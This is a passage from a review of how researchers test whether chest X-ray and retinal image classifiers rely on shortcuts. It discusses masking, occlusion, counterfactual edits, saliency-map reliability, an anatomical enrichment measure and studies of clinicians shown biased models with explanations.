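For all five findings, networks trained on full images also did better with the lungs hidden than with only the lungs visible. With only the exact lung area visible, their AUCs for atelectasis, effusion and pneumonia were near chance or below it. This looks like classifier B, but an exact lung mask can remove the disease from the "lungs only" images and leave it in the others, because an enlarged heart lies between the lungs and effusion collects around them. Keeping the whole rectangle raised the AUC considerably,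 as we would expect if the exact masks had removed useful anatomy.

A radiology resident read some of the masked radiographs and found only two of 35 conditions when the lungs were hidden, one of them an enlarged heart that was still visible. This makes it more plausible that the network relies on a shortcut, although a network can also detect signs of disease that a doctor does not notice.

The retinal results looked more reassuring. The AUC was 0.68 with full images, 0.78 with only the disc, 0.58 with the disc removed and 0.44 with a rectangle around the disc removed. Hemelings and colleagues, cited by Sourget and colleagues, had found good glaucoma detection in other retinal photographs after removing the disc. Glaucoma also thins the nerve fibres around the disc, so that result need not mean the classifier used a shortcut. A specialist should confirm that the mask covers every place where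 the disease can appear before a tester treats success on masked images as a fault.

### Masks create unfamiliar images

Covering the centre of a radiograph with a large black rectangle produces an image unlike any ordinary radiograph. A drop in AUC may therefore come from the unusual input rather than the missing anatomy, which makes an unchanged AUC easier to interpret than a lower one.

A control box helps separate these explanations. Haynes and colleagues' random boxes lowered the AUC by 0.001 to 0.059, so the mere presence of a black box probably didn't cause the much larger drop in the Wehbe network. The control should be the same size as the real mask and ideally cover an area with similar contrast.

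Retraining the network on masked images makes the masks familiar and shows whether the visible area contains enough information to predict the label. It cannot show whether the original classifier used that information, since the new network may learn cues that the old one ignored. Sourget and colleagues tested the original networks on masked images and also trained new ones on them.

Retraining also makes later tests harder to interpret. Sourget and colleagues ran their retrained networks on unmasked NIH radiographs. Networks trained without the lungs had AUCs from 0.51 to 0.63, which fits the idea that their shortcuts did not transfer. But full images were unfamiliar to these networks, so part of the drop in performance could come from the change in masking. Networks trained only on the exact lung area did almost as badly, with AUCs from 0.53 to 0.60. Masking the NIH images in the same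 way would have separated the two effects.

### The outline of a mask can reveal the answer

A mask that exactly follows the outline of the lungs hides their contents but leaves their shape visible. The gap between the two black areas shows the width of the heart, and a large effusion can change the lower edge of the outline. Wargnier-Dauchelle and colleagues, cited by Sourget and colleagues, found that the shape of the brain can help a network classify MRI scans.

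Sourget and colleagues tested how mask size affected their glaucoma networks by enlarging the mask only in images with glaucoma. For the network trained on the disc alone, the smallest enlargement they tried raised the AUC to 1.0. Real mask sizes do not separate patients with and without glaucoma this clearly, but the result shows that the network had learned to use the size of the visible area. Disc size alone is not a sign of glaucoma, so the AUC of 0.78 may partly reflect a shortcut within the correct region.

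A rectangle removes the exact outline, though its height and width still carry some information about the anatomy. Using one fixed rectangle for every patient would remove that information too, but it would hide too much in small patients and too little in large ones. Haynes and colleagues warn that automatic masking software may misplace the lung boundary in severely diseased lungs, so the quality of the mask can itself become a clue to the diagnosis.

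### Redundant cues and cues inside the lungs

Patch occlusion can miss evidence that appears in two places. Suppose a classifier's log odds depend on the whiter of two patches, one in each lung. If the patches are equally white, hiding either one leaves the log odds unchanged because the other remains. The occlusion map then shows zero at both positions, although hiding both patches would remove all the evidence.

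Hiding patches in pairs would reveal reliance on redundant cues, but 256 patches form 32,640 pairs. LIME and SHAP reduce the number of tests by sampling combinations. Region masking hides redundant cues together when they lie in the same region, but not when one lies in the lungs and the other outside them, as with classifier C. A tester needs the results for both masks to detect that arrangement.

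Source cues can also remain in the area the tester keeps. Teixeira and colleagues' networks could identify which collection an image came from using the lungs alone. In *Artificial Intelligence applied to chest X-Ray images for the automatic detection*, Arias-Londoño, Gómez-García and Moro-Velázquez (2020) reached 91.5% accuracy with a method that first isolates the lung region, which they describe as the worst but most explainable of their three approaches. Because they compiled their images from different sources, that accuracy could still partly reflect differences in processing within the lungs. A test at hospitals that each supplied both positive and negative cases would be better evidence than a more exact mask.

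The same limit applies when developers crop images to improve performance, as Wang did with breast ultrasound, because any source cues within the lesion remain.

### Blurred fills and counterfactual images

Blurring a region changes an image less abruptly than covering it with gray. Sadanandan and Behzadan compared both methods on CheXagent, a vision-language model built for chest radiographs. They hid either the area a radiologist had marked or a random area of the same size, and measured how much the model's preference for its answer weakened. On VinDr-CXR images, hiding the marked area weakened it more than hiding a random area did, by 0.568 with gray and 0.692 with blur, so the gray fill had not created the difference. On PadChest images, the difference was only 0.038 and could have been due to chance. A model can therefore depend on the marked area in one collection without clearly doing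 so in another.

Blurring works poorly for large, smooth findings. It removes the edges of a small nodule, but a large effusion still appears as a white area. Filling the region with generated, plausible healthy tissue can look more realistic.

A counterfactual image shows how the same patient's radiograph might look with one thing changed, such as whether a pacemaker is present. The tester compares the classifier's scores for the original and edited images. Sourget and colleagues cite two methods that use diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. Weng and colleagues automatically create a mask that limits where the model can edit. Pérez-García and colleagues give the model a text instruction and two masks, one for the area to change and one for the area to preserve.

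The second mask addresses a weakness in the redrawn COVID-19 images of DeGrave and colleagues, where the lungs, markers and borders all changed together. If the markers and borders stay the same, they cannot cause a change in the score. But a generator trained on pooled data may have learned the same shortcut as the classifier. When removing pneumonia, it might also replace one hospital's image grain with another's inside the lungs. A tester can check for this by running a source-prediction network on the edited images. If the predicted hospital changes, the edit altered more than the disease, so the change in score cannot be attributed to the disease alone.

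## Whether attention to the right region shows that a classifier is reliable

Developers often present saliency maps as a reason to trust a classifier. An international guideline that Chapagai and colleagues cite lists explainability among six principles for trustworthy AI in health care. According to Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, recent regulatory guidance has also called for explanations as protection against a model's errors. In its strongest form, the argument has four steps:

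1. The saliency map shows which parts of the image the classifier used.
2. Those parts lie in a region that matters for the diagnosis, such as the lungs.
3. What the classifier used in that region is evidence of the disease.
4. A classifier that uses evidence of the disease will be right, at this hospital and at others.

A classifier can satisfy any one step in the argument from attention to reliability and fail the next, and better maps would repair only some of the failures. The argument still has appeal, because a classifier that relies on a marker in the corner will fail wherever the markers differ, while pneumonia looks much the same in Boston and Hanoi. Some researchers build this idea into training. In *Learning To Focus*, Hossain (2026) guided networks towards the relevant anatomy and reported better classification on eight collections, including X-rays, skin images, tissue slides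 and heart scans.

### Whether the map shows what the classifier used, and where

A saliency map can look right and still describe the classifier poorly. Qiu built the PACE map to locate findings better, but it was the least faithful of the three maps tested. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* argues that, for models that answer questions in text, a map of where the model attends does not establish that the answer depends on the image. To establish that, a tester has to alter the image and check whether the answer changes. A hospital can avoid the weakness of saliency maps by using an occlusion test instead.

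Maps also often highlight the wrong place. In the comparison on Stanford images, their hit rate was at most 0.575, against 0.888 for radiologists. In *Do deep chest X-ray classifiers explain where they look?*, Zain, Mahamud and colleagues (2026) measured what share of each map's total fell inside boxes that at least two of three radiologists agreed on. Even for correct predictions, the best of their three networks reached only 15.3%.

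The boxes may account for some of the poor localization. Qiu notes that a single radiologist drew each ChestX-ray14 box after seeing the name of the finding, which software had extracted from the report. A radiologist who knows what to look for may mark an area that others would leave unmarked. Poor localization is a reason to distrust current maps, but more accurate maps and more careful outlines could reduce it.

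### What else the right region contains

A more serious objection is that even a perfectly accurate map gives only a location, and the masking tests showed that the lungs can contain traces of the image's source as well as signs of disease. The NIH-trained network that detected pneumothorax much better in patients with drains could produce a map centred on the collapsed lung, and a radiologist would see nothing wrong with it.

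A classifier can be wrong even when its map highlights real disease. Zain and colleagues examined 1,528 maps from networks trained on VinDr-CXR, including false positives where the network had predicted the wrong finding. In those cases, the maps concentrated on real abnormal areas more than expected by chance, with a pooled difference of 9.8%. For example, a classifier might label a patch of old scarring as pneumonia. The map would highlight the scar, and a reader could easily take the visible abnormality as confirmation of the diagnosis.

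For the Swin-B transformer, 51.4% of missed findings were "attentive" misses, in which the map highlighted the finding but the classifier did not report it. These included every missed case of cardiomegaly. The audit covered one collection and left out pneumothorax, consolidation and atelectasis, so the percentages may not hold elsewhere. The DenseNet-121 also narrowly failed the test that replaces trained weights with random ones, which makes its maps less trustworthy than the others.

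### Correct evidence and wrong decisions

A classifier that uses only real signs of disease can still make bad decisions, because a decision depends on a threshold as well as on the evidence. A class activation map leaves out the constant *b* in the log odds, so two copies of a DenseNet-121 that differ only in *b* produce identical maps for every patient. Lowering *b* by 2 in one copy lowers all its log odds by 2, which in the earlier example cut sensitivity from 82% to 42%.

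Ranking also transferred much better than thresholds when Chapagai and colleagues moved their networks from NIH to Stanford data. Over the eight findings that the collections share, the average AUC fell only from 0.857 to 0.824 for the DenseNet-121 and from 0.844 to 0.803 for the transformer. But the DenseNet-121's sensitivity for cardiomegaly fell from 0.409 to 0.136, although its AUC for that finding was still above 0.82, and the transformer detected no edema. Some sensitivities rose, such as the transformer's sensitivity for atelectasis, which went from 0.495 to 0.700.

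This objection refutes the claim that a classifier using the right evidence will be right elsewhere. Improving the maps cannot answer it, because the threshold and the local prevalence are not in the image.

### Training networks to use the right region

Attention to the right region might at least make a classifier more likely to work at a new hospital. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, tested this by pushing networks towards the right region and measuring whether performance and saliency maps improved together. The researchers initially expected that both would improve.

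In one experiment, the task was to detect cardiomegaly in a pool of PadChest and NIH images. Half of the images were positive and half came from each source, but 90% of the positives came from PadChest in the training set and from the NIH in the test set. A network that used only the source would have an AUC of 0.90 on data like the training set and 0.10 on the test set, by the formula for ranking patients by source alone. A second experiment had the same design, with pneumonia in place of cardiomegaly and the direction of the X-ray beam in place of the source.

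Viviano and colleagues trained an 18-layer convolutional network in several ways. The simplest method shuffled the pixels outside the region of interest during training, which destroyed any shapes there. Another, called activation difference, gave the network each image in both its full and its shuffled form and minimised

*L*(disease) + λ‖features of the full image − features of the shuffled image‖

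The second term is the distance between the two lists of features, which is small only if the network ignores what lies outside the region. An adversarial version trained a discriminator to tell the two lists apart and rewarded the network when the discriminator failed. Two other methods, GradMask and Right for the Right Reasons, penalised large input gradients outside the region.

The table gives averages over ten training runs. Overlap is the intersection over union between the region of interest and the brightest pixels of an integrated-gradients map, taking as many pixels as the region contains.

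| Training | AUC, source shortcut | Overlap | AUC, beam shortcut | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no shortcut in the data | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.76 | 0.10 |
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Shuffled surroundings | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.08 |
| Activation difference | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.02 |
| Adversarial | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.05 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.08 |
| Right for the Right Reasons | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.05 |

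With the source shortcut, activation difference raised the overlap from 0.33 to 0.58, above the 0.42 of the network trained on data without a shortcut. But the resulting AUC was only 0.73, compared with 0.93 for that network, so a hospital that chose between the two by their maps would have chosen the much worse classifier. With the beam shortcut, the same method raised the AUC from 0.20 to 0.68 even though the overlap fell from 0.05 to 0.02.

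The maps did contain some information. Ordinary networks had lower overlap when their training data contained a shortcut, and maps averaged over hundreds of images showed more weight on the shoulders. But a hospital could see these differences only by comparing the network with one trained without the shortcut, which it would not normally have. An overlap of 0.33 means little by itself, because a good network scores 0.42 on one task and 0.10 on another.

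Viviano and colleagues also built artificial images in which attention to the right region did go with better predictions. The network had to tell one cross from two, and a small box in a bottom corner revealed the answer during training. When they reversed the position of the box, the ordinary network ranked nearly every pair of images wrongly, with an AUC near zero. Methods that moved the saliency map away from the box also improved the AUC. The box was separate from the crosses, so ignoring its location removed the shortcut. But a difference in contrast between hospitals affects the whole radiograph, including the lungs, so no region of interest can exclude it.

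The experiments have several weaknesses. The training sets had only 5,542 and 2,696 images, and the complete reversal of the shortcut was more extreme than most hospitals will encounter. The region of interest for cardiomegaly was only a circle that excluded the edges of the image. Viviano and colleagues also tuned the methods on validation images with the same reversed correlation as the test images, which a developer could not do for an unknown hospital. They ask for more research before concluding that maps and performance are unrelated. The results still refute the claim that attention to the right region guarantees good performance, because one counterexample is enough to do so.

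These results also matter for interpreting the gains that Hossain reports. Guiding a network's attention may well improve its performance, as several of these methods did when the data contained a shortcut. But the improvement has to be measured on patients, because the attention map may get better even if the classifier does not. Guidance can also make a classifier worse. When the data contained no shortcut, the activation difference method lowered the AUC for cardiomegaly from 0.93 to 0.63, with large differences between runs.

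### Measuring how much of a map falls on the chest

A radiologist who sees a map beside a prediction wants to know whether that prediction is correct, which is a narrower question than whether the classifier is good in general. Chapagai and colleagues tested whether maps help to show when a prediction is correct. They counted each pairing of a radiograph with a finding as one decision, which gave 303,768 decisions for each of their two networks across images from the NIH, Stanford and Hanoi.

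They summarised each map by its anatomical enrichment:

*E* = (share of the map's total that falls on the chest) / (share of the image that the chest covers)

Suppose the chest covers 51,200 of the 102,400 pixels in a radiograph, or 50%. If the map's values add up to 500 over the whole image and 400 over the chest, the chest's share is 80%, and *E* is 0.80/0.50, or 1.6. A map spread evenly over the image has an *E* of 1, and a map entirely on the chest has the maximum of 2.

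To define the chest, the team used software to outline the lungs and heart, then drew a single boundary around both, extending it slightly at the bottom, where fluid collects. On average, 96% to 99% of the area that radiologists had marked in the three collections fell inside this boundary. The measure counts anywhere inside the boundary as "the right region". It can therefore detect a classifier that relies on the corners of the image, but it gives the same value to a map that highlights a diseased lobe and one that highlights the healthy lobe beside it.

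Dividing by area only partly corrects for differences in how hospitals frame the chest, because tighter framing alone can still lower the enrichment of a concentrated map. A map entirely on the chest scores 2 at a hospital where the chest fills 50% of the image, but 1.56 at one where it fills 64%. An even map scores 1 at both.

Before the analysis, Chapagai and colleagues wrote down three hypotheses about positive calls. The first was that maps for the same finding would be less concentrated on the chest at a new hospital. The second was that wrong calls would have less concentrated maps than correct ones. The third was that adding enrichment to the classifier's confidence would help detect wrong calls at new hospitals.

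### Changes in the maps at new hospitals

For the DenseNet-121, maps became less concentrated for five of six findings at Stanford and four of ten in Hanoi, and more concentrated for none. The median for cardiomegaly fell by 0.23 at Stanford. These changes cancelled out in the overall figures because the hospitals had different mixes of findings. The transformer's overall median rose by 0.20 at Stanford, and in Hanoi its maps became less concentrated for four findings and more concentrated for two.

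A monitoring system could use such changes in the attribution maps to detect that the images differ in some way. But the direction of the change depended on the network and the finding, so a change alone does not show whether performance has fallen. Chapagai and colleagues' results show that maps can change without a matching change in reliability. They cite a study of lung attribution by Mamun and colleagues (2026), which found that reliability can also change without the maps changing much, since calibration got worse at external sites while attribution inside the lungs stayed largely stable.

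### Whether the maps identified wrong calls

The table shows how well each measure ranked correct positive calls above wrong ones, with 0.5 as chance. Confidence is again the margin from the operating threshold. The last column shows the change when enrichment is added to a combination of the margin and the agreement between an image and its mirror image. Chapagai and colleagues fitted that combination on half of the NIH test patients and applied it unchanged to the other half and to the two external sites.

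| Network and site | Confidence | Enrichment | Change from adding enrichment |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121, NIH | 0.646 | 0.484 | +0.002 |
| DenseNet-121, Stanford | 0.607 | 0.487 | −0.009 |
| DenseNet-121, Hanoi | 0.685 | 0.618 | −0.023 |
| ViT-B/16, NIH | 0.660 | 0.524 | +0.000 |
| ViT-B/16, Stanford | 0.656 | 0.536 | +0.005 |
| ViT-B/16, Hanoi | 0.681 | 0.522 | +0.002 |

Enrichment was nearly useless except for the DenseNet-121 in Hanoi, where confidence still did better. The confidence intervals rule out a gain above 0.011 from adding enrichment, for either network at any site, which is more informative than only failing to find an effect.

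A classifier makes a confident false alarm when an image contains a feature that the model scores as strong evidence of disease. A shadow that resembles pneumonia is one example, and it appears in the chest, as real pneumonia would. The DenseNet-121's correct and incorrect positive calls both had median enrichments between 1.55 and 1.67 at every site, and fewer than 3% of positive calls scored below 1. A reader who checked whether the map was on the chest would have approved almost all of these calls, although about half or more were wrong.

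Enrichment did carry information about negative calls. Missed findings tended to have more concentrated maps than correct negatives, since many were near misses in which the evidence was real but too weak to pass the threshold. The margin already detects most near misses. Still, when Chapagai and colleagues refitted the combination with labels from Stanford, adding enrichment improved the detection of missed findings by 0.030 for the DenseNet-121 and 0.052 for the transformer. In Hanoi, the DenseNet-121 gained 0.024. These gains are the best result for the maps in the study, and they required local labels.

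### Why the relationship reversed in Hanoi

Adding enrichment made the DenseNet-121's error detector worse in Hanoi because the relationship between enrichment and accuracy was reversed there. At the NIH, once confidence was taken into account, calls with more concentrated maps were slightly more often wrong, so the fitted formula gave enrichment a weight of −0.071. When the team refitted the formula in Hanoi, the weight was +0.348. The detector fitted at the NIH therefore scored calls with more concentrated maps as less reliable, although in Hanoi such calls were more often correct at a given level of confidence.

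The evidence for a negative relationship at the NIH is weak. Enrichment alone had an AUC of 0.484 there, with an interval from 0.468 to 0.502, so there may have been no relationship. The evidence that the relationship changed between sites is stronger. On samples of up to 500 radiographs per site, the AUC of LIME enrichment rose from 0.496 at the NIH to 0.600 in Hanoi, and that of SHAP enrichment rose from 0.454 to 0.556, so Grad-CAM alone did not cause the change.

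The mix of findings probably explains much of the change. Suppose a classifier makes 100 calls of an enlarged heart, always with an enrichment of 1.9, and 100 calls of infiltration, always with 1.4. Enrichment then can't distinguish correct calls from incorrect ones within either finding. If 30 of the heart calls and 40 of the infiltration calls are correct at Hospital A, enrichment has an AUC of 0.45 across all the calls. If 80 of the heart calls and 20 of the infiltration calls are correct at Hospital B, the AUC is 0.80.

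The real data resemble this example. In Hanoi, the DenseNet-121 made 195 infiltration calls, with a median enrichment of 1.33. Only 58 radiographs there showed infiltration, so at least 137 of the calls were wrong. The model's cardiomegaly calls had a median enrichment of 1.94. Within single findings, the typical AUC of enrichment was 0.51 at the NIH and 0.53 in Hanoi. A hospital can't rely on a rule of this kind, because the rule's usefulness depends on which mistakes the classifier makes locally, and nobody knows that in advance.

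Research on surgical videos found a similar inconsistency. *A multi-institutional study using artificial intelligence to provide reliable and fair feedback* describes a system that rates surgeons' skill and explains its ratings. The study compared two groups of surgeons, who operated on prostate glands of different sizes. The explanations were more reliable for one group at the hospital that supplied the training data (0.54 against 0.47), equally reliable for both at a second hospital, and more reliable for the other group at a third (0.63 against 0.58).

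### Limits of the enrichment study

The NIH results are less certain because the labels were mined from reports. Qiu cites a radiologist's review of about 700 images from ChestX-ray14 and one other collection, in which the labels' positive predictive values were mostly 10 to 30 percentage points lower than documented. Some of the calls counted as wrong at the NIH were therefore probably correct, and their maps would look like those of other correct calls. Poor labels cannot explain the whole result, because enrichment was also at chance at Stanford, where radiologists supplied the labels.

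The study tested only one summary of each map. Measuring whether the highlighted area matches the usual site of each finding might work better, and so might measuring the disagreement between Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP. The team also did not ask radiologists to use the maps, and a radiologist might notice things that a single number leaves out.

Both networks also learned from a single source, so they couldn't learn the differences between hospitals that a classifier trained on pooled data can use as shortcuts. If a pooled classifier relied on markers at the edge of the image for many of its calls, enrichment might identify those calls well. The DenseNet-121 made very few calls of that kind, so the study can't show how useful enrichment would be for a classifier with a visible shortcut.

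### Clinicians who saw the explanations

Jabbour and colleagues tested whether people notice such a shortcut when a map shows it. They recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each participant read up to nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest radiographs and laboratory results, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease were as causes. Two cases came without model predictions, three with predictions from a standard model, and three with predictions from a deliberately biased one. Half of the participants also saw image-based explanations.

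| Condition | Accuracy compared with no model |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with explanations | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with explanations | −9.1 points |

Clinicians working without a model were right 73.0% of the time. The biased model lowered their accuracy, and adding explanations recovered only 2.3 percentage points of that loss (confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). This interval is consistent with a moderate benefit but not with a full recovery.

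According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations showed that the biased models were using plainly irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. The maps revealed the faults, as their defenders say they should, but most of the harm remained. The participants were not radiologists and made their decisions in a survey, so specialists who use a system every day might do better. Training readers to interpret the maps might also help, though this experiment did not test that.

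A smaller study found little benefit from saliency maps even without a biased model. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes 35 neurosurgeons who read 25 brain MRI scans, first alone, then with a model's predictions, and then with saliency maps as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the predictions and to 88.5% with the maps, but the second increase was not statistically significant. Since the conditions always came in the same order, practice may have contributed to both increases.

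The same review describes a survey in which 97 clinicians rated Grad-CAM explanations highly for clarity and trust. Such ratings are poor evidence of safety, because a map that makes readers more confident in both correct and wrong calls will score well without correcting the wrong ones.

### Finding a fault and ruling one out

Saliency maps have nevertheless helped researchers find real problems. They drew DeGrave and colleagues' attention to laterality markers and image borders in COVID-19 classifiers, and the marker swap then confirmed the suspicion about the markers. Viviano and colleagues credit earlier studies with using maps to diagnose shortcuts in pneumonia and hip-fracture models. A computer can produce thousands of maps quickly, and someone looking through them may notice a cue that nobody would have thought to test.

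A clean set of maps is much weaker evidence than a suspicious one. Suppose that 30% of the classifiers offered to hospitals rely on a serious shortcut, and that a review of the maps flags 40% of these and 5% of the sound classifiers. The review misses the other shortcuts because they lie inside the lungs or are spread across the image. Among 1,000 classifiers, it would flag 120 with a shortcut and 35 without one, so a flag raises the probability of a shortcut from 30% to 77%. It would clear 180 with a shortcut and 665 without one, so a clean result lowers the probability only to 21%.

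Those figures are invented, but the imbalance arises because a map can miss some kinds of shortcut. A clean result is more convincing if the tester also uses methods that can detect those shortcuts, such as editing the image or comparing errors between hospitals.

Reviewing a model before use also differs from checking one patient's result because the review can draw on thousands of images. A pattern such as bright corners will stand out even if each map is unreliable, and engineers have time to test the suspicion with an experiment. A radiologist checking one patient has a single map and no time for an experiment. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), cited by Chapagai and colleagues, argue in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* that explanations added after a decision give false reassurance about individual patients. The enrichment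 results support this argument for maps that look anatomically plausible. A map centred on the lungs gives the radiologist almost no reason to trust the classifier's result, although one centred on an image corner is a reason to distrust it.
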